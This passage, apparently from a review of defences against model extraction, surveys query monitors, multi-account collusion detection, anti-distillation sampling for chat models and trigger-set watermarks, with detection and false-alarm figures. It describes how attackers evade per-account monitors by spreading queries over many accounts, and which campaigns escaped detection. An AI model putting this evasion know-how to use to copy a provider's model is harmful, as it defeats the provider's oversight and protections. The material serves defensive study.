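Like PRADA, VarDetect treats each account as one user, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts. *SAME* favours judging each query separately for this reason. *Model Extraction Defense using Modified Variational Autoencoder*, a thesis by Gupta, one of VarDetect's authors, describes a monitor that uses a similar encoder but rejects individual queries that look like outliers, whichever account they come from.

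On digits and clothing, this version rejected over 98% of attack queries and about 0.05% of honest ones. In the earlier example of a service with a million queries a day, it would reject about 500 honest queries a day, instead of 9,990 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But both tasks use small, simple greyscale pictures, which probably makes outliers easy to recognise, and the thesis abstract gives no such figures for colour photographs.

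FlowGuard also judges each query separately. It trains a generative model on legitimate data, uses it to estimate how likely each query is, and refuses the unlikely ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96.5% and 100% of the queries from two attacks that generate pictures, but it also refused 17% of honest queries. These rates did not change when the attacker used 100 accounts, while PRADA's detection rate fell from over 80% to zero. PRADA could not have detected the attack in that comparison, because the attacker sent only 200 queries, two per account, and PRADA needs more than 100 distances before its first test.

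FlowGuard's results may not carry over to ActiveThief because its experiments used only synthetic attack queries. The paper notes that generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar natural images than to their training data.

Another approach is to look for accounts that work together. FDINet compares the feature distances of two suspicious accounts and treats them as partners if a statistical test finds no significant difference. FDINet reports over 91% accuracy on a simulated service with 100 customers, of whom 2 to 20 were working together. But each account sent 50,000 queries, more than ActiveThief's whole budget. With only a few hundred queries per account, the test would miss more differences and so more often mistake unrelated accounts for partners.

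The most extensive test of this idea was on chat models. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites an Anthropic report of an extraction campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Khilar added simulated campaigns with 50 accounts to records of real chat traffic. Each account sent no more queries than a typical user, and per-account monitors caught almost none of the campaigns.

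Khilar's monitor instead looks for a group of accounts whose queries, taken together, are unusual compared with those of groups of ordinary users in past weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns, such as one that sent generated maths problems, in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. On the development data, an MMD test applied to all of a week's traffic did worse, catching the maths campaign in 60% of weeks and raising false alarms in 11.6%, although Khilar had set its false-alarm rate to 1%.

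Ordinary users also act in groups, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. Khilar argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Honest researchers who ran a standard maths benchmark from three or ten accounts would have set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. Campaigns designed to avoid detection often succeeded, but those that escaped every detector improved the copy at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

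The group monitor also had an easier task than a real provider would. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those it examined, whereas 50 attacker accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or less. Query monitoring was more useful in combination with other evidence. If payment or network records had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, comparing queries identified 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

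Honest users of a traffic-sign service send much less varied queries than those of a chat service, so a group of accounts that all send pictures of kitchens might be easier to find. Khilar did not test image classifiers.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* defends chat models without requiring the provider to identify the attacker's accounts. Chat models choose their words partly at random, and the defence ties that randomness to the topic of a question and the number of times the account has asked about it. A single account gets normally varied answers, but accounts that ask similar questions tend to get similar answers, so extra accounts add less new information. On a set of school maths problems, training on ordinary answers raised one small model's accuracy from 43.6% to 73.4%, while training on the defended answers raised it only to 62.7%. The defence would not help an ordinary image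 classifier, which already gives every account the same answer to the same picture.

### Tracing copies with watermarks

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, argue that identifying malicious queries is too difficult in practice for a provider to rely on, and propose a watermark instead. The owner trains the victim to give a chosen wrong label to a secret set of trigger pictures. In their CIFAR-10 example, the triggers are 500 pictures with a pattern derived from the "truck" class, and the victim labels them "frog". A suspect model that also labels them "frog" is probably a copy.

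Extraction tends to erase such watermarks. The attacker doesn't know the triggers and never sends them, so the copy learns the victim's ordinary behaviour but not its responses to the triggers. To prevent this, Mei and colleagues train a simulated copy on the victim's answers, test whether it has picked up the watermark, and adjust the victim until it does. The adjustment lowered the victim's accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-100.

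They then copied the victims using Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The table shows how often the copies gave the secret label to the triggers. SSW-S is the best of the earlier methods they tested on these two victims, and it also uses a simulated copy.

| Victim's answers | Victim | Older watermark without rehearsal (EWE) | SSW-S | T2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | CIFAR-10 | 15.0% | 89.6% | 99.9% |
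| Probabilities | CIFAR-100 | 50.8% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Labels only | CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| Labels only | CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 34.8% | 68.7% |

Even the lowest T2S result, 68.7%, would be strong evidence. At that rate, a copy gives the secret label to about 343 of 500 triggers, while the CIFAR-100 models without a watermark did so less than once on average.

The watermark's success rate rose from 95.4% to 98.5% when the attacker queried the CIFAR-100 victim with off-topic photographs from Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 training pictures. Mei and colleagues suggest that training on the main task partly suppresses the watermark for familiar pictures but not for unfamiliar ones. However, they tested off-topic queries only on a victim that returned probabilities, and they did not use active learning. The watermark therefore remains untested under the conditions of ActiveThief's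 main experiments, in which the attacker used active learning to select off-topic photographs and received only labels.

As with DAWN, the owner must be able to query the copy. This is possible when an attacker offers the copy as a rival service, but not when the attacker uses it privately to prepare adversarial examples. By the time those examples reach the victim, the copy has already served its purpose.
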